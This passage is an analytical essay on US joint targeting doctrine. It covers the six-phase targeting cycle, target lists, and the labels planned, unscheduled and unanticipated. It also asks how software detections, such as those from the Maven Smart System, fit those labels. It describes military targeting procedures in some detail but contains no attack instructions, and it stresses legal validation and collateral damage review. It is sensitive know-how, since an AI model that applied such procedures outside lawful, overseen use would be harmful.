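# Algorithmically nominated targets and the planned or unanticipated distinction in joint targeting doctrine

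## How joint targeting works: the cycle, the lists and the daily order

In joint targeting, a US force that combines several services selects targets, ranks them and matches a response to each. Staff do much of this work days or weeks ahead and some of it within minutes during operations. A planned target is one they selected and planned for in advance, while a target of opportunity is one that nobody selected for action in the current cycle. The label affects who approves a strike and how thorough the prior review is.

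Software complicates the sorting of targets because it can propose them at any hour. Suppose a program that searches drone video flags a vehicle as a probable missile launcher at 03:00, after the orders for the day's strikes have gone out. The duty staff must decide whether it is a launcher they know and have planned to strike, a launcher they know but left out of the day's plan, or a vehicle they have no record of. The answer depends on a set of lists and the process that fills them.

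### The doctrine and its standing

The main text on joint targeting doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*. The definitions here come from the edition dated 28 September 2018, which replaced the one dated 31 January 2013. It is unconfirmed whether a later edition has replaced it.

A joint publication has less force than law but much more than advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe its guidance as authoritative, so forces follow it unless the commander judges that "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". If it conflicts with a manual of the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps, the joint publication prevails unless the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs has given more current and specific guidance. In a coalition, US commanders follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified. A commander who departs from doctrine for good cause is still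 bound by the law of war and by the rules of engagement, the directives on when and how force may be used.

Wording differs slightly between documents. The student guide from the Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains targeting staff at Dam Neck, Virginia, calls the last phase of the cycle "targeting assessment". The current edition of the doctrine, published in 2018, changed the name to "combat assessment". The school presents its guide as a supplement to doctrine.

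### The six phases of the cycle

In joint targeting doctrine, a target is an entity that performs a function for the adversary and that staff are considering for action. It may be a facility, a person, equipment, an organisation or something virtual, and the action need not be lethal. Staff take each target through a six-phase cycle, though they may work on several phases at once.

Phase 1 covers the commander's objectives, guidance and intent. Under direction from the President and the Secretary of Defense, the joint force commander (JFC) sets the purpose of the operation and the conditions that define its end. Targeting guidance follows from these and includes priorities, criteria for finding and identifying targets, and the actions that forces may take against them. It also includes the criteria for a time-sensitive target, one so dangerous or so valuable that the JFC will divert forces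 from other work to engage it. The JFC also uses the guidance to delegate any approvals.

In phase 2, target development and prioritization, analysts start with a whole enemy system and work down to single objects. A ballistic missile force, for example, might consist of launcher vehicles, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores, deployment areas and the roads between them. A single launcher matters mainly because of its relation to the rest. The Joint Targeting School teaches that this analysis must begin well before operations and continue throughout them, using whatever peacetime material exists. Staff may shorten it in a crisis, but they must still gather enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for a strike. The target lists are also part of this phase.

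In phase 3, capabilities analysis, staff identify what makes the target vulnerable, assign capabilities that could exploit the weakness, discard the options that are not feasible and estimate the effects of those that remain. A weapon that could destroy a target might still be discarded as infeasible, for example because the target is in a country where US forces have no authority to use lethal force. The last step includes collateral damage estimation (CDE), in which trained and certified personnel describe for the commander the level and extent of the risk that a strike poses to civilians and protected objects. Staff need an estimate for each type of weapon they expect to use, since a different weapon can change the result.

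Phase 4 is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. Planners in the air, land, maritime and special operations components pair aircraft, munitions and sensors with particular targets. The JFC then approves the draft list of ranked targets, with or without changes, or rejects it. After approval, the components issue orders to their units. Intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again before the decision, especially if considerable time has passed since staff validated the target.

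In phase 5, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. The situation may have changed by then, so staff check whether a planned target still serves the objectives, whether its location is correct and how a strike would affect other friendly operations. They also need positive identification, which is based on observed characteristics such as appearance or electronic emissions. Dynamic targeting, the faster process for current operations, takes place in this phase.

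In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts judge what the action achieved and whether to strike again. The results of a strike may take days, weeks or months to become clear, and secondary effects can take longer.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the cycle as neither time-constrained nor rigidly sequential, so it has no fixed length. Yet the definition of a target of opportunity depends on what staff selected "during the current joint targeting cycle". In practice, the time limits seem to come from the tasking order, which covers a set period.

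### One launcher on its way through the lists

An analyst might have first noticed the launcher at a garrison several weeks before the 03:00 alert and proposed it as a potential target. This proposal is a target development nomination. At this stage the launcher has met only basic criteria, and it goes on a list of entities that need further work.

Staff should now open an electronic target folder for the launcher. The folder is a set of web pages and links, held in central repositories, with the intelligence, operational, planning and legal information on one entity. Staff file it under an alphanumeric identifier from an approved national database. Any later restriction on striking the launcher should also appear in the folder. Anyone who receives a new detection can compare it with this existing record.

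Once the work on the launcher meets intermediate standards and passes the command's own quality control, staff move the launcher to the candidate target list. Everything on that list is still in development and not yet validated.

Two checks can follow. The JFC may start vetting, an optional process in which intelligence agencies help to establish that analysts have correctly characterised what a target is and does. The agencies' replies clarify risk and uncertainty but do not limit the commander's authority to strike. In validation, a target validation board or similar body checks that a target meets the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

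The text is slightly inconsistent about how vetting and validation fit together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say candidates are validated "once vetted", but warn against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from high-risk cases. The sensible reading is that a target can proceed to validation without vetting if the JFC sees no particular risk of mischaracterisation or of dual civilian and military use.

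If the launcher passes validation, staff enter it on one of two lists. The joint target list (JTL) holds validated targets that forces may engage without special restrictions. The restricted target list (RTL) holds equally valid targets that carry limits, such as a duty to coordinate with a particular agency or a ban on cluster munitions. Mobile phone towers that the adversary uses might go on the RTL, since disabling them might also cut off service to friendly forces. Nobody may exceed a restriction until the headquarters that imposed it agrees.

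A target can be on the JTL or RTL without anyone intending to strike it soon. To propose striking the launcher in a particular period, an organisation, normally a component, must select it from one of these lists and add it to its own target nomination list for that period. Staff compile the nominations into a draft of the joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL), the ranked list that the JFC approves and maintains. The air component normally prepares the draft with liaison officers from the other components.

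If the draft contains more targets than the force can engage in the period, planners draw a cut line. Forces will most likely engage the targets above it. The line is only an estimate of resources, so a target above it may go untouched, and forces may strike one below it if priorities or available aircraft change. Only targets that have reached the nomination lists or the JIPTL need advanced development, which includes identifying the precise points that weapons should hit. A launcher that has stayed on the JTL may therefore have complete legal validation but no detailed attack plan.

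The no-strike list is separate from this sequence. It contains objects and entities that international law or the rules of engagement protect from military operations, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries that are not party to the fighting. Staff update it continuously. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not consider it a target list, because nothing on it is a target. Forces may, however, strike a target on the RTL if they follow its restrictions.

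### The tasking order and the 24-hour rhythm

After the JFC approves the JIPTL, air planners draw up a master air attack plan. The air component then issues an air tasking order, which turns the ranked list into missions and assigns them to units. Land and maritime forces have their own instruments, such as fire support plans and fragmentary orders. A fragmentary order amends an existing order without rewriting it.

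Current operations, which usually cover the present 24-hour execution period, set the daily rhythm. While one group of staff oversees today's missions from the joint operations centre, others work on future operations and on plans further out. Deliberate targeting, the slower process that produces planned targets, supports all three time horizons. Current operations more often call for dynamic targeting, because an opportunity may pass before staff can include the target in the next order.

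At 03:00, then, the launcher from the garrison could have a mission against it in the current order, be below the cut line, be on the JTL with no nomination for the day, or still be a candidate awaiting validation. The vehicle on the road might also be a different launcher. The software's detection alone doesn't show which of these is true, so someone has to match the vehicle in the video to a record and then check how far that record has advanced.

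### The six steps of dynamic targeting

Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, staff may repeat the steps and run them in parallel.

1. Find: staff detect an emerging target, a detection that meets enough criteria to merit evaluation, and make a first judgment of what it is.
2. Fix: they focus sensors on it, locate it, identify it positively and work out how much time they have.
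3. Track: they keep it under observation, decide which sensors to devote to it and update the time available.
4. Target: they choose a weapon and a method, satisfy any restrictions, assess the risk, make sure that the strike will not interfere with friendly forces, and reach a decision.
5. Engage: the responsible officers order the strike and send the order to the unit, which carries it out while they monitor it.
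6. Assess: analysts judge the result, report it and recommend a further strike if the first fell short.

The first three steps and the last depend heavily on sensors and intelligence, while the fourth and fifth, targeting and engaging, require more people, forces and decisions. Faster detection by software would speed up only part of the process, and could leave the officers at the fourth step with more cases to decide in the same time. The Joint Chiefs refer readers to a more detailed manual for all four services, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting*, whose latest known version is from 2022. Its distribution is restricted, so the public has only the more general account of the six steps in the joint publication.

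The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint, as an illustration, an account of an operation in Afghanistan that combined prepared and improvised work in a single night. Combined Joint Task Force 180 had chosen a target in the Sami Ghar mountains and used intercepted signals, human sources and imagery to establish its pattern of movement. On 16 September 2003 intelligence sources detected it outside a remote village. Staff used imagery to assess possible collateral damage, and an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and fired. The same evening a drone on a scheduled flight spotted about 25 fighters leaving through a narrow valley, and the task force used the sighting to plan further attacks. The account, from an article by five military authors in an artillery journal, gives the military's own figure of eight enemy dead. It does not record which doctrinal label staff gave to the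 second group.

Planned targets go through the same six steps on the day of the strike. Staff use the steps to confirm decisions they have already made about a planned target, and sometimes to change or cancel them, whereas many of those decisions are still open for a target of opportunity. An observer who saw staff fix and track the launcher could not tell from that alone whether it was a planned target.

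## What planned, unscheduled and unanticipated mean

The launcher's label depends on what staff had recorded and decided before the alert at 03:00. If staff had listed the launcher but not selected it, it is an unscheduled target, as is every other validated target that they left out of the current plan. A two-way division into "planned" and "unanticipated" omits this category.

### The four definitions

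In the 2018 edition of the doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into two categories and associate two types of target with each. Deliberate targeting produces planned targets, which are "known to exist in the operational environment with engagement actions scheduled against them". The operational environment is, roughly, the whole setting in which the force operates. Planned targets are of two types:

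- A scheduled target is one that forces will engage at a specific time.
- An on-call target has planned actions but no specific delivery time. The commander expects to locate it soon enough to carry them out.

Forces use dynamic targeting against targets of opportunity. These meet the criteria to achieve the commander's objectives, but staff did not select them for action during the current cycle. They too are of two types:

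- An unscheduled target is a known target on the JTL or RTL that is not in the current plan, for one of three reasons. Nobody nominated it, someone nominated it but it did not make the JIPTL, or staff did not expect it to be available for engagement within the cycle.
- An unanticipated target is "unknown or not expected to be present in the operational environment" and is on neither the JTL nor the RTL. Staff have to evaluate it as a candidate target to determine whether and when to engage it.

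Forces can have reason to strike an unscheduled target within the cycle if its priority, access to it or the applicable permissions change. An unanticipated target may also need to be struck within the cycle. If it does not, analysts develop it and submit it for validation, and once it is on a list it could become a planned target in a later cycle.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that all targets except unanticipated ones "should flow from deliberate targeting". Staff should therefore have developed and validated an unscheduled target through this slower process, even though they will engage it through the faster one. An unscheduled target differs from an on-call target in whether staff planned to strike it this cycle, and from an unanticipated target in how much staff had established about it beforehand.

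According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each category of targeting is "aligned with the planning phase in which the target is identified and prosecuted", and timing is the main factor in choosing between them. A target's mobility, danger or value has no direct bearing on its label. A fuel depot that hasn't moved in twenty years is an unscheduled target on any day when it is on the joint target list but nobody has selected it. If there is a mission against a launcher at 04:00, the launcher is a scheduled target even though it moves every few hours.

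### Three questions in order

The doctrine has no checklist for assigning a label, but the definitions reduce to three questions. Before asking them, staff have to find the detected object's record or establish that it has none.

1. Is it a validated target on the JTL or RTL? If not, treat it as unanticipated.
2. If it is on a list, did staff select it for action in the current cycle? If not, it is unscheduled.
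3. If they selected it, did they set a time for the action? If so, it is scheduled. Otherwise it is on-call.

The order matters because if the day's plan doesn't include the launcher, someone who checks only the plan will put a validated target with a full record in the same group as a vehicle that nobody has seen before.

A candidate target, which analysts know about but nobody has validated, fits the definitions badly. Under the main text's definition it cannot be unscheduled, because it is on neither the JTL nor the RTL. It is not literally unanticipated either, since analysts may have watched it for weeks and expect it to be where it is. In the glossary, however, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define an unscheduled target as a target of opportunity that is "known to exist in the operational environment", with no mention of lists. A launcher still on the candidate list would be unscheduled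 by that definition.

The lists are the better guide here. The main text uses "candidate target" for what staff must evaluate when they meet an unanticipated target, so the unvalidated launcher counts as unanticipated. Calling it unscheduled would imply that it had been validated. This is an odd use of "unanticipated", because the category will include some targets that staff expected.

A target below the cut line is also hard to classify. Suppose the JFC approves a JIPTL with the cut line still on it, and the launcher is below the line with no aircraft assigned. None of the three reasons for calling a target unscheduled applies exactly, because staff nominated the launcher, it made the list, and they may well expect to find it. But it is not a planned target either, because a place on the JIPTL is not enough without an engagement action against the target. "Unscheduled" is the closest fit,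 because the broader definition of a target of opportunity depends on whether a target has been selected for action.

### How the terms changed

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) divided targets into planned and immediate. Immediate targets were those that staff had identified too late, or had not selected in time, for the normal process. An "unplanned immediate target" was one that staff knew existed but had not detected, located or selected in time, and an "unanticipated immediate target" was one whose existence was unknown or unexpected. A diagram in the document marks planned and unplanned targets as "known" and unanticipated ones as "unknown". The definitions did not specify what record, if any, counted as knowing that a target existed.

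The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) introduced "deliberate" and "dynamic" as names for the two categories of targeting. It kept "planned" as a description of targets and replaced "immediate target" with "target of opportunity". The targeting process and the targets themselves were now described in separate terms. Because dynamic targeting could now also handle changes to planned targets, the name of the process no longer showed which kind of target it involved.

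The 2007 edition also relaxed the definition of an on-call target. Under the 2002 definition, staff had to locate such a target early enough for deliberate planning. From 2007, the commander only had to expect to locate it in time to carry out actions already planned. A hidden launcher that would have been an unplanned immediate target in 2002 could therefore be an on-call target in 2007 if staff had prepared a strike against it.

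The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2013) began using target lists to distinguish unplanned from unanticipated targets. An unplanned target was a known target on "a target list" that staff had not selected, for any of the three reasons that remain in the 2018 text. An unanticipated target was not on a list. Staff could check the lists to tell the two apart, but planned and unplanned targets still overlapped. The 2013 edition still gave targets on the joint target lists of an operations plan as examples of planned targets, so a listed launcher that nobody had selected matched both that example and the definition of an unplanned target.

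In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced "unplanned" with "unscheduled", and the glossary records the substitution as a change to the Defense Department's dictionary. They also replaced the vague "a target list" with the JTL or RTL, so that only validated targets could count as unscheduled. They removed the overlapping examples of planned targets and added to this passage the statement that all but unanticipated targets should come from deliberate targeting.

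| Edition | Main division of targets | Known but not selected | Unknown or unexpected | Role of lists in separating the last two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Planned and immediate | Unplanned immediate | Unanticipated immediate | None stated |
| 2007 | Planned and of opportunity | Unplanned | Unanticipated | None stated |
| 2013 | Planned and of opportunity | Unplanned | Unanticipated | On "a target list" or not |
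| 2018 | Planned and of opportunity | Unscheduled | Unanticipated | On the JTL or RTL, or on neither |

The new word, "unscheduled", suits a target on which staff have already done a good deal of planning. But it can mislead, because an on-call target has no scheduled time and yet is not an unscheduled target. The 2018 definitions use "scheduled" in two senses. Staff "schedule" actions against all planned targets by writing those actions into a plan, but only a scheduled target has a fixed time.

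### Cases near the boundaries

A mobile launcher that analysts know about but cannot find might have any of three labels. If it is on the JTL and aircraft have orders to strike it when it appears, it is an on-call target. If it is on the JTL but staff gave it no mission because they did not expect to find it that day, it is unscheduled. If analysts know only that the enemy has launchers of this kind, and this one is on neither list, its absence from the lists makes it unanticipated. Analysts don't know its location in any of the three cases, so a missing location cannot be what distinguishes the labels.

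On-call targets involve both deliberate and dynamic targeting. In the glossary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that staff determine the action through deliberate targeting and trigger it through dynamic targeting once they detect or locate the target. The general statement about planning phases does not clearly classify these targets, because staff identify them in one phase and strike them in another. The definitions class them as planned because staff have already decided to prepare an action. An official report that a strike was "dynamic" therefore does not establish that the target was one of opportunity.

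A target that is on the JTL without a mission is unscheduled, even if it turns up where nobody expected it. Suppose the launcher from the garrison is listed in this way and appears beside a port 200 kilometres away. It was "not expected to be present" there, which sounds like an unanticipated target, but staff also did not expect it to be available for engagement, which is one of the reasons for calling a target unscheduled. It counts as unscheduled because it is on the JTL. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's glossary supports this reading, since it describes an unanticipated target as one that was unknown or not expected "to exist", and staff already knew that the launcher existed.

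The launcher's label could change if it crossed into another commander's area. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a JTL covers only one JFC's operational area. If the neighbouring commander's lists do not include the launcher, it would seem unanticipated for that command, even though another US headquarters has a complete folder on it. The label depends on a particular command's lists and plans, so two commands may correctly label the same vehicle differently.

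A time-sensitive target (TST) can belong to any of the four types. The 2018 diagram of the categories shows TSTs as a band across all four, alongside similar bands for sensitive targets and component-critical targets. A target is sensitive if the President or Secretary of Defense reviews the planned action against it. Component-critical targets meet the criteria for a TST but lack the JFC's approval as one. For example, a bridge could be both sensitive and scheduled, and a launcher could be both time-sensitive and on-call.

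The Joint Chiefs of Staff are less consistent about TSTs in the text. In the first chapter they write that these targets are normally "known but not located" and "must be engaged through dynamic targeting", but in the second they write that forces engage them through either deliberate or dynamic targeting, usually dynamic. The second statement agrees with the diagram and the older editions. In 2002 the Joint Chiefs of Staff stated that TSTs could be planned or immediate, and in 2007 they gave TSTs as an example of targets that staff plan deliberately and normally engage dynamically. The need for speed is a reason to prepare in advance, so many TSTs should be planned targets.

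### Anticipating a class and anticipating an individual

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2018 that staff must have "fully anticipated" time-sensitive targets and planned for them in advance, yet the band for these targets in the diagram crosses the column for unanticipated targets. Both can be true if staff anticipate a class of target, such as launchers of a certain model, but not the particular launcher that appears on the road.

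The two examples of a TST in the same chapter show the difference. One is a sought-after enemy leader whom intelligence has just located. Staff know who this person is and may have a complete folder, so they had lacked only a place and a time. This target would be on-call or unscheduled, assuming the leader is on the JTL or RTL. The other is a vessel carrying weapons of mass destruction that sensors have just detected heading towards the force. There may be no record of that ship. If there is none, it would be unanticipated, even though the JFC had anticipated that kind of threat and given it the highest priority in advance.

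Earlier editions were more explicit about the role of classes. The 2007 edition defined a TST as a target "or target type" that the JFC had designated. The 2013 and 2018 editions have "set of targets" instead, which could mean a list of individual targets or everything that fits a description. The 2013 edition also allowed staff to "pre-validate" targets such as mobile ballistic missiles before anyone had detected them. It allowed forces to use dynamic targeting against targets that had the characteristics of a TST but had not been named by the JFC.

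The same ambiguity affects the phrase "known to exist", on which the distinction between unscheduled and unanticipated targets partly depends. Suppose intelligence analysts estimate that the enemy has forty launchers in the area, and staff have listed twenty-five of them. A launcher from the other fifteen then appears. On the class reading, the estimate is enough to make it known to exist, so it is an unscheduled target, or at least not an unanticipated one. The individual reading requires a record of that particular launcher, and because there is none, the launcher is unanticipated.

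The 2018 main text favours the individual reading. Staff keep folders and validate targets entity by entity, and an estimate of how many launchers the enemy owns is not an entry on either list. Support for the class reading comes mainly from the glossary, where the definition of an unscheduled target requires only that the target is known to exist.

But a listed target may be a group, such as an organisation, which weakens the individual reading somewhat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also recognise "target elements", the features or parts that enable a target to function. If staff have validated a missile brigade as a target, one of its launchers might be an element of that listed target, which would make it unscheduled, or a separate target that is not on any list, which would make it unanticipated. The definitions do not settle this, and the answer probably depends on how staff wrote the brigade's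 entry.

Each reading has a drawback. If knowing the class were enough, hardly any military vehicle would be unanticipated in a war against a familiar army. The label would apply only to surprising kinds of object, and "unscheduled" would no longer mean that anyone had examined the particular vehicle. If staff must know of the individual vehicle, many vehicles of exactly the types they expected count as unanticipated, so the label is a poor guide to whether staff were surprised. The individual reading is still the stronger one, because it keeps the link between the unscheduled label and validation, and the commander can still prepare for whole classes through priorities and criteria. The choice matters a good deal for software that can detect a type of vehicle without recognising the individual one.

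### Air Force, Australian and NATO doctrine

The terms also appear in the US Air Force's own doctrine, *Targeting*, which has separate chapters on deliberate and dynamic targeting. On-call targets involve both, since staff plan for them through deliberate targeting and engage them through dynamic targeting.

Like the US edition of 2007, the Australian Defence Force's *Targeting* replaced "planned" and "immediate" with "deliberate" and "dynamic". It did so to match allied doctrine. In the Australian account, deliberate targeting helps the commander shape the battlespace through planned targets, while dynamic targeting helps manage and control it through targets of opportunity. Both texts pair the processes with the same types of target, but the Australian one emphasises the purpose of each process, while the US one emphasises timing.

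US and NATO doctrine differ most clearly on what counts as a target. In the 2021 edition of AJP-3.9, the alliance's joint targeting doctrine, NATO defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to create specific effects. The US definition is narrower because it requires the target to perform a function for the adversary. The United States entered a reservation on this point and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO coalition targeting. In a further reservation, it withholds support from glossary terms that do not meet NATO's own rules on terminology.

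An earlier US reservation shows what the narrower definition excludes. When NATO (2016) published a version of AJP-3.9 that allowed targeting against a range of actors, not just adversaries, the United States objected that its own joint targeting is "only against a named adversary in an approved plan or order". Suppose a coalition wants to influence a local militia through radio broadcasts, but no plan or order names the militia as an adversary. NATO staff could treat the militia as a target and plan the broadcasts weeks ahead. Under the US position, the militia is not a target for joint targeting, so none of the four labels applies to it, even if staff know it well.

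## What a machine nomination is, and which label it can bear

"Nomination" has two main senses in joint targeting. When a program draws a box around a vehicle in a drone video, the duty staff may say that it has nominated a target, but the box fits at most one of these senses. Here, "machine nomination" means any software output that proposes an entity for targeting, whether a detection, a match to a record or a place in a ranking. These outputs relate to a target's record in different ways, so they do not all lead to the same label.

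### Two senses of "nomination"

A nomination for development, such as the one an analyst made for the launcher at the garrison, is a proposal to do more work on an entity and does not commit anyone to a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on target development, has annexes with specific guidance for each of five target types, so a program that proposes vehicles would presumably have to supply different information from one that proposes people.

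A nomination for engagement comes later and proposes action against a validated target in a set period, such as the day covered by one air tasking order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name component commanders, national agencies, supporting commands and the JFC's own staff as the sources of these nominations, and do not include software. If a program recommends the listed launcher for tomorrow's strikes, its output becomes a nomination for engagement only when one of these organisations adopts it.

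Machines can contribute more to nominations for development. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that aircraft targeting pods, radar warning receivers and special operations forces may be the first to detect a potential target. They describe the output of the "find" step in dynamic targeting as potential targets "detected and nominated for further development". That description applies even when the staff may have to strike within the hour. A box that a machine draws around an unfamiliar vehicle is therefore at most a nomination for development.

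"Nominate" also has looser uses. Components nominate targets for the JFC's list of time-sensitive targets, and during dynamic targeting, staff nominate a way to engage a target. The ambiguity matters most when someone reports a number. "The system nominated 300 targets overnight" could mean 300 objects that nobody has validated, or 300 validated targets that the software recommends for the next order.

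### Detections, matches and rankings

| Software output | What it corresponds to in doctrine | What staff still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh detection | An emerging target, if it meets enough criteria to merit evaluation | What the object is, and whether a record of it exists |
| Match to an existing record | Whatever the record describes | Whether the match is right, and what status the record has |
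| Re-ranking of listed targets | Advice on the nomination lists or the draft JIPTL | Whether an organisation adopts it and the JFC approves it |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list five outcomes for an emerging target in the find step. Staff may recognise it as a target with planned actions and confirm, change or cancel those actions. They may judge it a potential target that needs dynamic targeting, or one that can wait for deliberate targeting. They may need to keep looking. Or they may discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. The same detection could therefore lead to a strike or to a listing that protects the object from one.

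Even a perfect detector of launchers would not establish which launcher it had found or whether that launcher was on a list. Suppose again that the enemy has forty launchers in the area and staff have listed twenty-five of them. If each is equally likely to be the one on the road, the chance that it is on a list is 25 in 40, or 62.5 per cent. The chance that it is the launcher from the garrison is 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent.

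A match requires something that connects this vehicle to one record, such as distinctive markings, a known electronic signature or an unbroken track from the garrison. Tracks are easily broken, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that if sensors lose a target, staff will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again. If the drone lost sight of the launcher for an hour in a town, the program might still report that it had the same vehicle, but the staff would have less reason to believe it.

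A correct match does not establish that the vehicle is a validated target either. The Defense Department keeps its target lists in the Modernized Integrated Database, which also holds the no-strike list and general intelligence on installations, military forces and population concentrations. An entity can have an identifier in the database without being a target. A match might therefore lead to a launcher on a target list, a candidate target still in development or a hospital.

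It also matters where the record is kept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff to use the national database and not to depend on local ones, but units may not always do so. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examined how AI could help with air tasking and ammunition supply. They found that much of the data such tools would need exists only in individual units, often in slides or spreadsheets with their own formats. If a program matched the vehicle to a row in a unit's spreadsheet, the unit evidently knew about the vehicle, but the match would not put it on the JTL.

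Re-ranking is different because every target in the ranking already has a place on a list. Suppose a program moves the launcher from sixtieth to twelfth in the draft JIPTL, and planners have drawn the cut line at forty. The launcher is above the line but still has no mission, because the JFC has not yet approved the list and planners have not yet assigned aircraft. If the new ranking arrives after the day's orders have gone out, it may give the commander a reason to divert an aircraft to the launcher. The launcher would remain unscheduled even if that aircraft struck it.

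### What the Maven Smart System is known to do

The best-known US system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows users the output of automated target recognition models alongside other intelligence. The models are separate from the platform and belong to a wider Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, which is what "Maven" alone refers to. US Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, relies on Defense Department demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, press reports and unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that integrates the software.

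New detections are the best-documented output. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects in images, find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts then review the labels.

CSIS calls this review "human validation of AI labeling", which could mislead a reader who knows the doctrine. In joint targeting, validation means checking a target against the commander's guidance and the law. The analyst here confirms that the box contains a launcher, which is closer to positive identification. A launcher that passes this review may still be on neither the JTL nor the RTL.

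Much less is public about matching. The platform puts sensor data, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. A former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that large language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. Such a pattern might help connect tonight's vehicle with the garrison. CSIS describes no function that compares a detection with an entry on the JTL or RTL.

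The documented ranking is of the means of attack. In the Defense Department's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. This helps with the "target" step of dynamic targeting but does not change the order of the JIPTL. Other systems may rank the targets themselves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe AI decision-support systems in general as able to show an officer in charge of a corps's fires the likely threats and their priority for engagement, but this does not establish that Maven re-ranks a JIPTL.

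The user can then order the strike from the same interface and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections between them. Combining the steps saves time, but it could also make it easier to go from a yellow box to a strike order without checking the vehicle's status on the lists, unless the interface shows that status.

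On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote to Pentagon officials that the Maven Smart System would become a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with a place in the defence budget. CSIS reports that he also ordered oversight to be transferred to Stanley's office within 30 days. The fiscal 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for the system and the Joint Fires Network, a complementary battle-management platform. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, every combatant command had licences by early 2026. The new status affects how the system is funded and managed, but it does not turn the software's outputs into validated targets or give them a doctrinal label.

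The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed name "target management" and "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among the platform's baseline capabilities, but the explainer does not describe either. It is therefore unclear whether the software can add an entry to the JTL, change a target's place on the JIPTL, or only display the two lists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that their knowledge of current systems is limited, partly because of classification and partly because new systems are spreading so quickly.

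### Joint doctrine on automation

In an appendix to the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define targeting automation as the use of computer systems, applications and databases to speed up the accurate development, recording and sharing of targeting information. They class it as "decision support technology". They say commanders should automate steps in the cycle where they can, for both deliberate and dynamic targeting, while insisting on careful analysis. The appendix notes that software already handles many parts of the process but that no single tool automates all of it.

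The Joint Chiefs of Staff worry that organisations may automate in incompatible ways and no longer be able to communicate clearly about targets, and that staff may be tempted to rely on the software in place of their own expertise. They give the example of a weather forecast that one machine passes straight to another. The person who uses it may not know the data's weaknesses or whether a weather specialist has reviewed it, and may then make a risky decision based on wrong or outdated information. A label that one program passes to another could cause the same problem. An officer who sees "unscheduled" beside a vehicle may not know whether a validation board produced that status or a program inferred it.

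The appendix does not attach any of the four labels, or any special approval, to targets that a machine has proposed. The drafters had probably considered software in nominations, because one of the packages they describe, the Joint Targeting Toolbox, supports "the nomination of relevant targets for attack". But most of the appendix is about storing, searching and exchanging information that people have produced, and little of it is about software that finds objects by itself. The omission is therefore weaker evidence about a yellow box than about a database query.

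The Chairman's instruction CJCSI 5140.01D contains the charter of a Targeting Automation Subcommittee. It is unconfirmed whether that charter specifies a label or an approval for machine nominations. On the 2018 text alone, the label for a machine nomination has to come from the general definitions, which allow four answers.

### Planned, because the commander approved the criteria

One could argue that the vehicle is a planned target even though nobody had heard of it before 03:00. The argument has three premises:

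1. Before operations, the JFC approved criteria for what forces should look for and what they may do to it.
2. The software only applies these criteria, so its output involves no new selection.
3. If a target fits criteria that the JFC approved in advance, staff have in effect selected it in advance, which makes it planned.

The first premise is sound, since the JFC's targeting guidance includes such criteria, and staff can often anticipate time-sensitive targets only as a class.

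The software probably does more than apply the criteria. The JFC approves a verbal description, such as "mobile launchers of this model", but the program applies a pattern it has learned from example images, and somebody has set the confidence threshold it must meet before it draws a box. A lower threshold produces more boxes around more kinds of vehicle. The JFC may have approved the description without seeing the threshold.

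The most serious difficulty is in treating a target that meets the criteria as one that has been selected. Targets of opportunity also meet the commander's criteria but have not been selected for the current cycle. If meeting approved criteria were enough to make a target planned, no target would count as a target of opportunity.

A machine-nominated target can count as planned if it is on-call, meaning that actions against it are planned but no time is set. Suppose staff have validated a missile brigade as a target, and two aircraft have orders to strike any of its launchers that enters a certain valley before dawn. A program then finds a launcher in the valley. If the brigade's target entry covers its launchers, this one is on-call, even though nobody had a record of the individual vehicle. The label depends on the entry and the aircraft's orders, so it would be the same if a soldier with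 binoculars had reported the launcher. Criteria without a planned action do not make a target planned, whether a person or a program applies them.

### Unanticipated, because the individual is on no list

The opposite answer treats every machine nomination as unanticipated, on the grounds that a program that searches by itself will find vehicles that are on neither the JTL nor the RTL. This usefully sends the vehicle to evaluation before anyone treats it as an approved target. It also fits the stronger reading of "known to exist", which requires a record of the individual vehicle.

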